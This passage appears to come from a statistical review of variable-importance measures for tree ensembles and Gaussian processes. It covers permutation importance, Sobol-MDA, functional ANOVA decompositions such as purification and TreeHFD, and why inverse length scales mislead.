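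To state the limits, let X′ be the inputs with Xj replaced by an independent draw from its own distribution, and let X−j be all the inputs except Xj. As the data grow, the scores converge to

train/test and Breiman–Cutler: E[(m(X) − m(X′))²]

Ishwaran–Kogalur: E[(m(X) − E[m(X′) | X−j])²].

The second limit contains an extra average because each tree shuffles the input independently. The forest averages its trees' predictions before computing the error, so it also averages over the random replacement values.

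Bénard and colleagues then break the limits into parts:

- A = E[Var(m(X) | X−j)], the variance that nobody can explain without Xj. This is the total Sobol index before dividing by the output variance.
- B = E[Var(m(X′) | X−j)], the same quantity after making Xj independent of the other inputs.
- C = E[(E[m(X) | X−j] − E[m(X′) | X−j])²], the shift in the average prediction that the shuffling causes at given values of the other inputs.

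The train/test and Breiman–Cutler scores converge to A + B + C, and the Ishwaran–Kogalur score converges to A + C. If the inputs are independent, then A = B and C = 0, so the limits are 2A and A. All three scores then rank inputs by their total Sobol indices, but the first two can be twice as large as the third for the same forest.

If the function is additive and the inputs are correlated, the limits are 2Var(mj(Xj)) and Var(mj(Xj)). In the earlier example of two thermometers and an unrelated input X3, all three inputs get the same score because their coefficients and variances are equal. However, X3 ranks first by loss of R² on removal and last by the R² it reaches alone. Bénard and colleagues think the score is quite relevant in this case for ranking inputs that experts will interpret, since correlation doesn't reduce it and inputs absent from the function get zero.

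### The term that grows with dependence

Correlation and interactions together distort the scores more. An example is the product X1X2 of two normal inputs with variance 1 and correlation r. For X1, the three parts are A = 1 − r², B = 1 and C = 3r². The output variance is 1 + r². The table gives the scores as percentages of that variance, with the Breiman–Cutler score halved to match the total Sobol index at r = 0.

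| r | A | B | C | Total Sobol index | Breiman–Cutler, halved | Ishwaran–Kogalur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 60% | 100% | 120% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.92 | 22% | 100% | 139% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.71 | 5% | 100% | 147% |

As the inputs become interchangeable, removing one of them reduces accuracy less and less, yet one permutation score stays the same and the other rises. The cause is C, which reflects both the structure of the function and the dependence among the inputs. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for it. Someone who wants a small set of inputs that predicts well would keep both inputs here because of their scores, even though either alone would do almost as well at r = 0.95.

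### Empty regions and masking

These limits assume that every combination of input values can occur, because a forest can learn m only where it has data. If two thermometers hang on the same wall, shuffling the readings of one creates rows in which one shows 30 degrees and the other shows 5, unlike anything in the training data. The forest returns the value of whichever leaf such a row falls into, so the score measures how the forest extrapolates.

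Bénard and colleagues show both problems in an example with five normally distributed inputs. The output is 1.5X1X2 when X3 is positive and X4X5 when X3 is negative, plus noise in both cases. The correlation is 0.9 between X1 and X2 and 0.6 between X4 and X5. They fitted a forest of 300 trees to 3,000 rows. In the table, the Breiman–Cutler scores are again halved, and all figures are fractions of Var(Y).

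| Input | Total Sobol index | Breiman–Cutler limit | Breiman–Cutler estimate | Ishwaran–Kogalur estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| X4 or X5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| X1 or X2 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

X1 and X2 have the smallest total indices but outrank X4 and X5 under both permutation scores. Ranked by the limit, they would also come above X3. Their Breiman–Cutler estimate is well under half of its limit because many of the shuffled rows fall into empty regions, where the forest can't reproduce the product. For X4, the limit is twice the total index, and the estimate equals the index only because it happens to fall short of the limit by half.

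Other researchers complain that correlation makes permutation importance too low. In *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that correlated inputs mask one another, because the forest can still use one when the other's values are shuffled. Suppose Y = X1 and a forest relies equally on k identical columns, X1 and its copies. Shuffling one column then changes only 1/k of the prediction, so its score falls to 1/k² of what it would be without copies, or about 6% with four columns. The two complaints are compatible, because masking occurs when the forest cannot distinguish the inputs, while the limits of Bénard and colleagues describe a forest with enough data to do so.

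For each input, the main method proposed by Zhou and colleagues drops the other inputs that correlate with it at given values of the output, then trains one forest with the input and one without it. The difference in accuracy is the corrected importance. In data on heart disease, this raised the scores of age and sex from almost zero to substantial values. They tested the method only on classification problems and judged the results by medical and other subject knowledge, without known true importances for comparison.

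That standard is weak, because most inputs in a medical data set are there for a reason, and a method that raises nearly all scores will look right. The corrected score also measures something different. For a thermometer in the earlier example, it would be the R² of 0.66 that one thermometer contributes without the other. This is useful for listing the inputs associated with the output. But suppose Y = X1 + ε, where all variables are normal, the noise has the same variance as X1, and X2 is related to Y only through its correlation of 0.8 with X1. At given values of Y, X1 and X2 still have a correlation of 0.69, so the method would drop X1 before assessing X2. X2 would then get an importance of 0.32, although it adds nothing once X1 is known. Zhou and colleagues expect overstatement to be negligible when the remaining inputs predict well, but in this example there are no useful inputs left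 after X1 is dropped.

### Sobol-MDA

A simple way to estimate the total Sobol index with correlated inputs is to retrain the forest without each input in turn and record the loss of accuracy. This is slow with many inputs. Bénard and colleagues designed Sobol-MDA to get the same quantity from a single forest by cancelling the splits on one input:

1. Drop the training rows and the out-of-bag rows down the tree. At every split on xj, send each row both ways, so that it may reach several leaves.
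2. Predict each out-of-bag row by the average output of the training rows that reach exactly the same set of leaves.
3. Average these predictions over the trees, compute the squared error, subtract the error of the original forest and divide by Var(Y).

This removes the dependence on the order of splits for the function that equals 1 when x1 and x2 both exceed 0.5. In the tree that splits on x1 first, cancelling x1 sends every row with x2 above 0.5 to the same two leaves, whose average output is 1/2. All other rows average 0, so the squared error rises from 0 to 1/2 × 1/4 = 2/16. Cancelling x2 instead gives every row with x1 above 0.5 the prediction 1/2, and the error again rises to 2/16. Both inputs get 67%, their correct total Sobol index, and the tree that splits on x2 first gives the same result.

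Bénard and colleagues prove that Sobol-MDA converges to the total Sobol index, even with dependent inputs and interactions, if the forest's rule for choosing splits is slightly modified. The theorem also requires trees with very few leaves relative to the number of rows, a stricter condition than the one for permutation importance. The time to compute Sobol-MDA for one input does not grow with the number of inputs, while the time to score all inputs by retraining grows with the square of that number.

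In the five-input example, Sobol-MDA gave 0.45 for X3, 0.08 for X4 and X5, and 0.05 for X1 and X2. The order is right and the values are close to the true indices of 0.47, 0.10 and 0.07. A harder test had 200 inputs in five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two inputs in a group. Only one input per group affected the output, and one of those five had twice the coefficient of the others. With 1,000 rows, the methods placed all five relevant inputs in the top five with these probabilities:

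| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sobol-MDA | 0.90 |
| Ishwaran–Kogalur | 0.33 |
| Breiman–Cutler | 0 |
| Retraining without each input | 0 |

The permutation scores gave high importance to irrelevant inputs correlated with the strongest one. Because the function in this test is additive, these scores converge to suitable values as the sample grows, so they fail only because the sample is finite. Retraining also converges to the correct values, but the version tested here splits the data several times, which makes its estimates very noisy.

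Sobol-MDA ranked the inputs much better than it estimated their total indices. The correlations and coefficients imply a total index of 0.092 for the strongest input and 0.023 for each of the other four. In Bénard and colleagues' printed example run, the estimates were 0.035 for the strongest input and between 0.002 and 0.005 for the others. The forest did not distinguish the relevant inputs from their 39 correlated neighbours, so cancelling one appeared to reduce accuracy only slightly.

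Bénard and colleagues also used the scores to discard inputs one at a time from two real data sets, on ozone levels and HIV. Sobol-MDA gave more accurate forests than the other scores did. It is better suited to this task than to finding every input associated with the output, because near-duplicate inputs all get scores close to zero.

### What a zero score means

Raskutti and colleagues use the term null importance, by analogy with a null hypothesis, for a precise definition of an irrelevant input. Besides the definitions based on the fitted function, statistical independence and interventions, they give one based on prediction error, under which an input is null if the best predictor that ignores it has the same expected error as the best predictor that uses it. For squared error, this holds exactly when the input's total Sobol index is zero.

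This condition is weaker than independence. Suppose Y = X1 + X2ε, where ε is noise with mean zero and X2 is independent of X1. X2 affects the spread of Y around its mean but not the mean itself, so the best prediction of Y does not use X2. Its total Sobol index is zero, even though the distribution of Y depends on it. Raskutti and colleagues show that detecting every such dependence requires predicting the whole distribution of Y and scoring that prediction.

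Permutation importance is better at identifying irrelevant inputs than at ranking relevant ones. Bénard and colleagues prove that, if all combinations of inputs can occur, B is zero exactly when A is zero. C is also zero in that case, because shuffling an input that m does not use changes nothing. All three versions therefore converge to zero for the same inputs as Sobol-MDA.

The agreement fails when one input is an exact copy of another. Removing the copy does not increase prediction error, so the copy is null by the definition based on that error, but shuffling it raises the error of any forest that uses it. Raskutti and colleagues associate permutation importance with this definition, along with leaving an input out and refitting, but that grouping is valid only if no input is redundant.

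An input can be essential and still have an impurity importance of zero in a single tree. This can happen when the target is the product of two inputs that are each −1 or 1. A split count of zero guarantees that the fitted trees ignore the input, but a small positive split count or impurity importance is no evidence that an input matters, because trees also split on noise.

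## Computing the functional ANOVA of a fitted tree ensemble

A tree's prediction is constant within each leaf, so the averages that define the functional ANOVA reduce to sums over leaves that can be computed exactly. This calculation is better than split counts and impurity importance, which also come from the structure of the trees but can rank inputs wrongly. One formula gives every Sobol index if the inputs are independent. When they are dependent, computing the components requires an iterative algorithm or a least-squares fit, and the analyst also has to know or estimate the inputs' joint distribution.

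### Sobol indices as a double sum over leaves

Leaf k of a tree stores a number μk and covers a box Rk, which is an interval of values for each input. If no split on the way to the leaf involves an input, its interval is the whole range. The prediction of an ensemble is

f(x) = Σk μk 1[x ∈ Rk],

where the sum runs over all leaves of all trees, and 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

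Now average f over all inputs outside a set u. With independent inputs, the outside inputs fall within a leaf's box with the same probability whatever the values of the inputs in u. Let dk be μk times this probability, and let Rk,u be the sides of the box that belong to u. Then

E[f(X) | Xu] = Σk dk 1[Xu ∈ Rk,u].

The covariance of two indicators is the probability that both are 1 minus the product of their separate probabilities, so

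Var(E[f(X) | Xu]) = Σk Σl dk dl [P(Xu ∈ Rk,u ∩ Rl,u) − P(Xu ∈ Rk,u) P(Xu ∈ Rl,u)].

Horiguchi and colleagues derived this expression for BART. If u contains only input j, dividing the expression by Var(f(X)) gives the first-order index. For a larger set, the analyst first subtracts the variances of all its smaller subsets. The total index of input j is 1 minus the share of variance explained by all the other inputs together, so computing it takes only one more double sum.

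The earlier tree predicts 1 when x1 and x2 both exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Only one leaf has a nonzero μk, so the double sum has one nonzero term.

- For u = {1}, dk is 1 × 1/2 and the bracket is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The variance is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and by symmetry x2 gets the same.
- For u = {1, 2}, dk is 1 and the bracket is 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16. Subtracting the two main effects leaves 1/16 for the interaction.

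Each of the three components therefore explains a third of the variance. Unlike impurity importance, these shares do not depend on which input the tree splits first.

For this formula, Horiguchi and colleagues assume that each input has a positive density over a bounded range and that the inputs are "mutually uncorrelated". The second condition is too weak, because the step that introduces dk multiplies probabilities, which is valid only for independent inputs.

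The double sum has one term per pair of leaves. An ensemble of 200 trees with three leaves each has 600 leaves, so each variance has 360,000 terms, and a BART analysis repeats the calculation for every posterior draw. Many of these terms are zero. If the path to a leaf has no split on any input in u, the leaf's indicator is always 1, so its covariance with every other indicator is zero. Horiguchi and colleagues give an example with ten inputs, five of which each affect a quarter of the leaves, where skipping the zero terms cuts the work for all first-order indices by a factor of 32. Skipping them helps little with total indices, because nearly every leaf depends on some input other than j. Horiguchi and colleagues expect most of their results to extend to random forests, but a forest of 500 trees with 1,000 leaves each would have 250 billion terms per variance before any were skipped, so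 the formula is best suited to ensembles of small trees.

The variance of a step function gives an input's first-order index, and the number of distinct cut-points on the input is the number of jumps in that function. Horiguchi and colleagues show how to make this count equal the index by giving every step the same probability and rescaling the heights to a spread set by the number of steps. Doing so discards the size of the jumps and the share of cases on each step, which determine how much an input matters.

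### Accuracy on test functions and a climate simulator

Exact formulas remove sampling error, but the indices are still those of the fitted ensemble. Horiguchi and colleagues measured the remaining error on five functions with known indices, with 500 simulated data sets per setting. The table shows the absolute errors summed over five inputs and averaged over posterior draws and data sets, when the noise variance is a tenth of the function's variance.

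| Function | First-order, 250 rows | First-order, 50 rows | Total, 250 rows | Total, 50 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman: one interaction and three main effects | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Friedman, modified so that x1 and x2 have no main effects | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| g-function: product of five one-input functions | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Bratley: alternating sum of products | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
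| Morris: all inputs and all pairs equally influential | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

BART did worst on the g-function with 250 rows, probably because a sum of small trees is an inefficient way to represent a product of five factors. In the modified Friedman function, the two interacting inputs have total indices of 0.335 each. A fit that missed their interaction completely and got everything else right would have errors of 0.34 for the first-order indices and 1.01 for the total indices, close to the 0.37 and 0.91 observed with 50 rows. BART evidently missed most of the interaction with 50 rows but found it with 250.

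Horiguchi and colleagues also compared BART with treed Gaussian processes, which fit a separate Gaussian process in each region of a tree, and recommended BART whenever the true function is unknown. BART was usually better with five inputs and always better with ten or fifteen. However, the sampling method used for the treed Gaussian processes seems to have failed in the larger cases. For the Friedman function with 15 inputs and the higher noise level, the average first-order error of the treed Gaussian process was 2.01. The true indices add up to 0.92 and valid ones cannot add up to more than 1, so a valid set of indices could be off by at most 1.92.

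Their real-world application was to En-ROADS, a public simulator of how climate policies affect global temperature. They varied 11 inputs, ran the simulator by hand at 110 combinations, and fitted BART to the predicted warming by 2100. Main effects accounted for more than 96% of the variance of the fitted model. Carbon price had a first-order index of 35.1%, followed by the energy efficiency of buildings and industry (16.1%), methane and other gases (14.4%) and economic growth (13.1%). Split counts differed less between inputs.

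A Gaussian process fitted to the same runs gave similar indices. On 37 new runs, BART's mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.97 for the Gaussian process, although BART predicted too little warming at the extremes. As in the measles example, the percentages depend on how the inputs vary, so raising the maximum carbon price would probably increase the carbon price's share.

### Purification

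Unlike policy inputs in a simulator, columns in a data set usually can't be varied independently. When they can't, dk is no longer a constant, and the components have to satisfy hierarchical orthogonality instead. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes these components for any piecewise-constant function whose input distribution is known.

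A fitted ensemble does not determine its own main effects. An analyst can add up all trees that split only on x1, all that split only on x2, and all that split on both, but the third group usually contains main effects too. For instance, the functions "both inputs are 1" and "at least one input is 1" look like different kinds of interaction. But when all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, both functions have main effects of ±0.25 and an interaction of ±0.25, and these effects differ only in the sign of the interaction.

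The algorithm stores the contribution of each pair of inputs in a table with one cell per combination of intervals. It then moves anything that a main effect could represent out of the table:

1. For each interval of x1, compute the weighted average of the cells, with weights from the input distribution. Subtract it from those cells and add it to the main effect of x1.
2. Do the same for each interval of x2.
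3. Repeat both steps until all these averages are zero.
4. Move the average of each main effect into the constant.

When interactions involve three or more inputs, the algorithm processes the largest sets of inputs first, then successively smaller ones. The predictions never change, because the algorithm adds to one table whatever it subtracts from another.

In an earlier example, two inputs agree in 80% of cases and the function is 1 if both are 1. The algorithm starts with everything in the interaction table and proceeds as follows.

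| Interaction table after | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Centring at each x1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Centring at each x2 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| Centring at each x1 again | 0.064 | −0.256 | −0.544 | 0.136 |
| Limit | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The algorithm converges to the interaction found earlier by solving linear equations. With uniform weights, one pass is enough. For other weights, Lengerich and colleagues state a theorem that the amount left to move at least halves at each step, but this example contradicts it. The adjustments are 0.16, 0.096, 0.058 and so on, each equal to the previous one multiplied by 0.6, the correlation between the inputs. At a correlation of 0.95, the adjustment after 50 further steps would still be 8% of its initial size. In their simulations almost everything moved in the first pass, but the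 weights were uniform or random, with no systematic dependence between inputs. The algorithm still converges for strongly dependent inputs, but more slowly than the theorem implies.

Purification can greatly change the interpretation of a model. Lengerich and colleagues fitted boosted trees to California house prices from the 1990 census. Before purification, the interaction of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, because the interaction table still contained the separate effects of the latitudes and longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco. This peak in the ocean disappeared after purification.

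The main practical difficulty is choosing the weights, which should come from the true input distribution, but this is rarely known. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two. In models that imitated COMPAS, a score of reoffending risk used in US bail decisions, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weights. Observed frequencies are the natural option, but they can be too sparse for pairs of inputs. An input with 200 distinct cut-points across the ensemble has 201 intervals, so a pair of such inputs has about 40,000 cells, most of which are empty if the data has only a few thousand rows.

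### TreeHFD

Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm avoids most of this difficulty by decomposing one tree at a time. It needs a sample of rows but no separate estimate of the input distribution.

1. **Build a grid.** Collect all cut-points on each input in the tree and extend every cut across the whole input space. For example, a tree with one cut on x2 and, in different branches, two different cuts on x1 has four leaves, but its grid has 3 × 2 = 6 cells. Bénard calls this the Cartesian tree partition.
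2. **Give each component one coefficient per cell.** Here the main effect of x1 has three coefficients, the main effect of x2 has two and the interaction has six.
3. **Relax the orthogonality condition.** In its original form, the interaction has to average to zero at every exact value of x1. A sample can't verify this, because most exact values occur only once. TreeHFD instead requires a zero average over all rows within each interval of x1, and likewise for x2.
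4. **Solve a least-squares problem.** Choose the coefficients that minimise the squared difference between the tree's predictions and the sum of the components, plus the squares of all the averages that should be zero. Setting up the problem only takes counts of the rows in each cell.
5. **Add up the trees.** The main effect of x1 in the ensemble is the sum of its main effects in all the trees, and the same goes for every interaction.

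Bénard proves that the relaxed condition still gives each tree exactly one decomposition into functions that are constant on the cells. As the sample grows, the estimates converge to this decomposition if the algorithm includes interactions of every order in the tree. Interactions are exactly uncorrelated with their main effects within a tree, but only approximately in the ensemble, because the trees have different grids. The approximation is good if the input density varies little within a cell.

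By default, TreeHFD stops at pairs of inputs and considers only pairs that occur on the same path of a tree. Any effect that requires a three-way interaction is left in the residual. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows. For shallow trees it doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but when there are many inputs it grows exponentially with depth. A full tree that used a different input at every split would have 258 pairs to consider at depth 6 and 8,194 at depth 10. For the deep trees of a random forest, the analyst therefore has to prune the lower splits or restrict the pairs to those near the top.

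Empty cells remain a weak point of TreeHFD. Bénard argues that the theory tolerates gaps in the data because every leaf contains at least one row, but the grid is finer than the leaves, so some of its cells can still be empty. TreeHFD gives these cells the value of a neighbouring cell. Ferrere and colleagues object that the method assumes full support, meaning that every combination of input values can occur, and that it is computationally limited to shallow trees. The first objection is most serious for data with many categorical inputs, where nearly all combinations are missing.

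### A simulated test of TreeHFD

Bénard tested the algorithm on six normal inputs with variance 1, where every pair had a correlation of 0.5. The output was

Y = sin(2πX1) + X1X2 + X3X4 + ε,

and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. X5 and X6 had no effect. He trained 100 boosted trees with XGBoost on 5,000 rows, and the decomposition took less than a minute on an ordinary computer. The true components are known: X2, X3 and X4 have the U-shaped main effects 0.4(x² − 1) of the correlated product, and X1 has the same curve plus the sine wave.

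He ran the same test on TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for computing Shapley values of tree ensembles, in a version that also returns pairwise interactions. TreeSHAP has two possible theoretical targets, which differ in how they fill in the inputs left out of a calculation. The observational target draws them from their distribution given the known inputs, while the interventional target draws them without conditioning on the known inputs. The table gives the mean squared distance of each estimated component from each target.

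| Component | TreeHFD to functional ANOVA | TreeSHAP to functional ANOVA | TreeSHAP to interventional target | TreeSHAP to observational target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| X2 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| X3 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| X4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| X5 or X6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| X3 and X4 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

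TreeHFD's total error over all components fell from 1.94 with 100 training rows to 0.21 with 5,000 and 0.14 with 10,000. Tree depth mattered little as long as the trees could represent interactions. The total error was 1.49 at depth 1, 0.34 at depth 2 and about 0.2 from depth 4 to depth 6.

Surprisingly, TreeSHAP came closer to the functional ANOVA than to either of its own targets for every component that matters except the main effect of X2. Bénard sees this as good news for TreeSHAP, whose output has lacked a clear theoretical meaning. It also suggests that TreeSHAP estimates its own targets poorly. The R package glex, which estimates the interventional target, came within 0.03 of it for every main effect and within 0.13 for the two interactions.

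The functional ANOVA is the closest target to TreeSHAP's estimates, but they are still not close to it. The interaction of X1 and X2 has a variance of 0.45, so an estimate of zero everywhere would have an error of 0.45, and TreeSHAP's error was 0.35. Its total error also stayed at about 1.2 from 1,000 rows to 10,000, so it apparently doesn't converge to the functional ANOVA. The distances are also sensitive to constants. The interventional target gives X3 a main effect of −0.5 at every value, so a flat estimate at zero would have an error of 0.25 despite having the right shape. Comparing curves after centring them would be a fairer test of which target TreeSHAP resembles. So far the resemblance has been observed in experiments but not proved.

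### Nine real data sets

Bénard then decomposed XGBoost models of nine public data sets, with interactions between at most two inputs. In the table, the residual is the mean squared difference between the decomposition and the ensemble's predictions, as a share of the variance of those predictions. The last two columns give the largest absolute correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects, which should be zero. They include only interactions with at least 1% of the variance, and a dash means there were none.

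| Data set | R² of the ensemble on new data | TreeHFD residual | Correlation, TreeHFD | Correlation, TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 50% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Airfoil | 95% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Bike sharing | 87% | 3% | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| California housing | 83% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Concrete | 94% | 0.4% | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| Nutrition | 20% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Parkinson | 96% | 1% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
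| Power plant | 97% | 0.1% | – | 0.90 |
| Superconductivity | 92% | 1% | – | – |

XGBoost's default trees can split up to six times along a path, so they could represent interactions among as many as six inputs. But in all nine cases, main effects and pairwise interactions accounted for at least 97% of the variance. An analyst can therefore plot nearly all of these ensembles' behavior as curves and two-dimensional maps.

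If main effects and interactions are strongly correlated, part of an input's own effect is in the interaction, and a plot of the main effect alone is misleading. In the California housing data, TreeHFD's curve for longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area that is barely visible in TreeSHAP's curve. TreeSHAP assigns 16% of the variance to the interaction of latitude and longitude, while TreeHFD assigns only 4%. On the bike-sharing data, by contrast, the two methods give similar curves, with peaks at commuting times and fewer rentals in very hot or cold weather.

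TreeSHAP's values were also noisier on all nine data sets. It often gave noticeably different main effects to cases with almost the same value of an input. This matters most to someone explaining a single prediction, who can't average the noise away.

### Overfitting carries over

A faithful decomposition copies the ensemble's mistakes. On the nutrition data, TreeHFD reproduced 97% of the variance of the ensemble's predictions, but the ensemble explained only 20% of the output variance on new data. Bénard calls this inherited overfitting. An input that is pure noise also gets a main effect if the trees split on it.

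Bénard proves that the squared distance between an estimated component and the true component of m is at most a constant times the ensemble's squared error, plus a term for the coarseness of the grids. In the simulated example, replacing XGBoost with a random forest that fit less well raised the error for the main effect of X1, which includes the sine wave, from 0.02 to 0.15.

Decomposition can make overfitting visible. Lengerich and colleagues applied purification to boosted trees that predicted deaths in intensive care, and found that some main effects became more jagged. Since purification leaves the predictions unchanged, the jaggedness must already have been in the interactions, where it was harder to see. The researchers suspect that tree ensembles tend to estimate interactions with high variance, and that restraining the interactions would improve accuracy.

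TreeHFD also needs access to the splits, which proprietary software may not provide. *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) instead fits a sum of products of one-input functions to the predictions of any black-box regressor, which makes main effects and interactions quick to compute. This fit adds its own approximation error. In a simulated example with eight inputs and 10,000 noisy observations, it captured 97% of the variance of the true function.

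## Length scales and sensitivity indices in Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process has one length scale per input, and many analysts rank inputs by length scale. This ranking can be badly wrong, because a length scale measures how quickly the function changes direction, not how much of the output variance the input explains. As with tree ensembles, each input's share of the variance has to be computed from the fitted function. A Gaussian process gives a distribution of functions, so each share also has a distribution.

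### One weight per data point

The earlier formula for the posterior mean is a weighted sum over the n rows of data:

mean(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where α = [K + σ²I]⁻¹y.

A linear regression has one weight for each input, while this formula has one weight αᵢ for each row. The kernel given earlier, known as the Gaussian or squared-exponential kernel, is a product of one factor per input:

k(x, xᵢ) = s² Πⱼ exp(−(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² / 2ℓⱼ²).

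Each row therefore contributes a bump that depends on all the inputs at once. For example, if a bump of height 1 is centred at (0, 0) and both length scales are 1, moving x1 from 0 to 1 lowers it by 0.39 when x2 is 0, but by only 0.24 when x2 is 1. Every bump contains an interaction, even if the true function is additive, and only the sum over all rows can be close to additive. Additive kernels, which have a separate term for each input, avoid these interactions.

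### Ranking inputs by inverse length scale

The practice of ranking inputs by 1/ℓⱼ goes back to David MacKay's work on neural networks in the 1990s. Its usual name is automatic relevance determination, or ARD. Cai (2026), in *Sparsity by Default*, explains the reasoning behind it. The analyst chooses the length scales, s² and σ² to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed outputs after averaging over all functions:

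log p(y) = −½ yᵀ[K + σ²I]⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises flexibility, because a prior that allows many different data sets gives each a lower density. If an input has no effect, a short length scale adds flexibility without improving the fit, so the maximisation lengthens it. As ℓⱼ grows, the kernel's factor for input j approaches 1 and the input drops out. Cai fitted 120 observations of a function that depended on only one of its two inputs. The relevant input got a length scale of about 1.7 and the other about 140.

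An inert input thus tends to get a long length scale. But the ranking relies on the converse, that an input with a long length scale has little effect, and that is false. A counterexample, with both inputs independent and uniform between 0 and 1, is

f(x) = 2x1 + 0.2 sin(4πx2).

The first term has variance 4/12 = 0.333 and the second 0.04/2 = 0.02, so x1 accounts for 94% of the variance. Yet f is linear in x1 but rises and falls twice along x2. Along input j, a function drawn from the Gaussian kernel switches between rising and falling √3/(πℓⱼ) times per unit on average, or about 0.55/ℓⱼ, regardless of s². Equating this rate to the number of turns per unit in f along each input gives the matching length scale.

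| Input | Share of variance | Turns between 0 and 1 | Matching length scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 94% | 0 | infinite |
| x2 | 6% | 4 | 0.14 |

Both inputs share one s², so a fit to data is a compromise, but x2 still requires the shorter length scale. Ranking by 1/ℓⱼ therefore puts x2 first, although it accounts for only 6% of the variance.

An input with a long length scale can have a large effect because, under the prior, the slope along input j has a standard deviation of s/ℓⱼ. If ℓ₁ is 10 and s is 20, a slope of 2 is typical. A long length scale implies a nearly flat function only if s is not also large. Length scales also have the units of their inputs, so Cai recommends standardising the inputs before comparing length scales.

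Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, showed the same failure in an experiment. Their function was a sum of eight sine curves, one per input, whose frequencies varied so that some curves were nearly straight and others strongly curved. They scaled the curves to have equal variance, so each input had a Sobol index of 12.5%. They fitted Gaussian processes to 200 simulated data sets of 300 rows each. On average, the nearly linear inputs had far lower inverse length scales than the curved ones.

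Piironen and Vehtari also tried leaving out each input in turn and fitting a smaller Gaussian process to imitate the full one. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. On average, all eight inputs scored equally on this measure. Piironen and Vehtari still recommend separate length scales for prediction, where the extra flexibility often improves the fit.

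The ranking is still used for computer simulations. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, compared seven kinds of sensitivity analysis on three environmental simulators and found that inverse length scales were not always as informative as Sobol indices. They therefore gave the Gaussian process a mean that was linear in the inputs, which leaves the length scales to describe only the remaining variation. In a model of river flow, the baseflow index and the groundwater time constant dominated the Sobol indices, and both had large slopes in the linear mean. The inverse length scales were large for the time constant and two other inputs but not for the baseflow index, presumably because its effect was mostly linear.

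### Estimating a length scale

A length scale is hard to estimate, even as a measure of how quickly a function varies. *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017) warns that data identify only the ratio of a length scale to s, and cites a 2004 theorem by Zhang. That theorem concerns Matérn kernels, which produce rougher functions than the Gaussian kernel. For one Matérn kernel, s² exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), data from a bounded interval determine s²/ℓ, but no amount of such data can distinguish s² = 1 and ℓ = 1 from s² = 2 and ℓ = 2.

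The theorem does not apply to the Gaussian kernel. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, review proofs that maximum-likelihood estimates of its length scale converge to the true value if the function is a draw from the process. But convergence is very slow. At the rate they cite for noisy data, going from 1,000 to a million observations of a one-input function would reduce the error by less than half. The warning therefore still holds in practice for this kernel. Cai describes the usual symptom, in which two fits with nearly identical predictions have visibly different length scales.

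A simulator or a regression function is usually one fixed function, not a draw from the analyst's prior. Pramanick and Karvonen proved the first results on estimating the Gaussian kernel's length scale in this setting, for one input between −1 and 1 and no noise. They give lower bounds on the estimate as the number of points n grows:

- Every length scale ℓ has its own space of functions, which shrinks as ℓ grows. If f lies in the space for ℓ, the maximum-likelihood estimate is at least ℓ in the limit, and the cross-validation estimate is at least ℓ/4.
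- If f contains no frequencies above some maximum, both estimates grow without limit, at least as fast as √(log n).
- If the strength of frequency ω falls off like exp(−a|ω|^γ) with γ above 2, both estimates also grow without limit, at least as fast as (log n) to the power (γ − 2)/2γ.

For very smooth functions, then, the "relevance" 1/ℓ shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, although the effect of the input stays the same. The guaranteed growth in ℓ is slow, since going from 100 points to 10,000 multiplies √(log n) by only 1.4. The theorems also require functions that decay far from the data, so they cover neither term of the example above, and the case of several inputs is still open.

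Their numerical experiments used sums of bell curves of different widths as test functions. With up to 100 points, both length-scale estimates approached √2 times the width of the narrowest curve. That curve's width, but not its height, determines which function spaces contain the sum. If this pattern holds generally, a low, narrow bump on a high, broad hill would determine the length scale by itself, given enough noise-free data.

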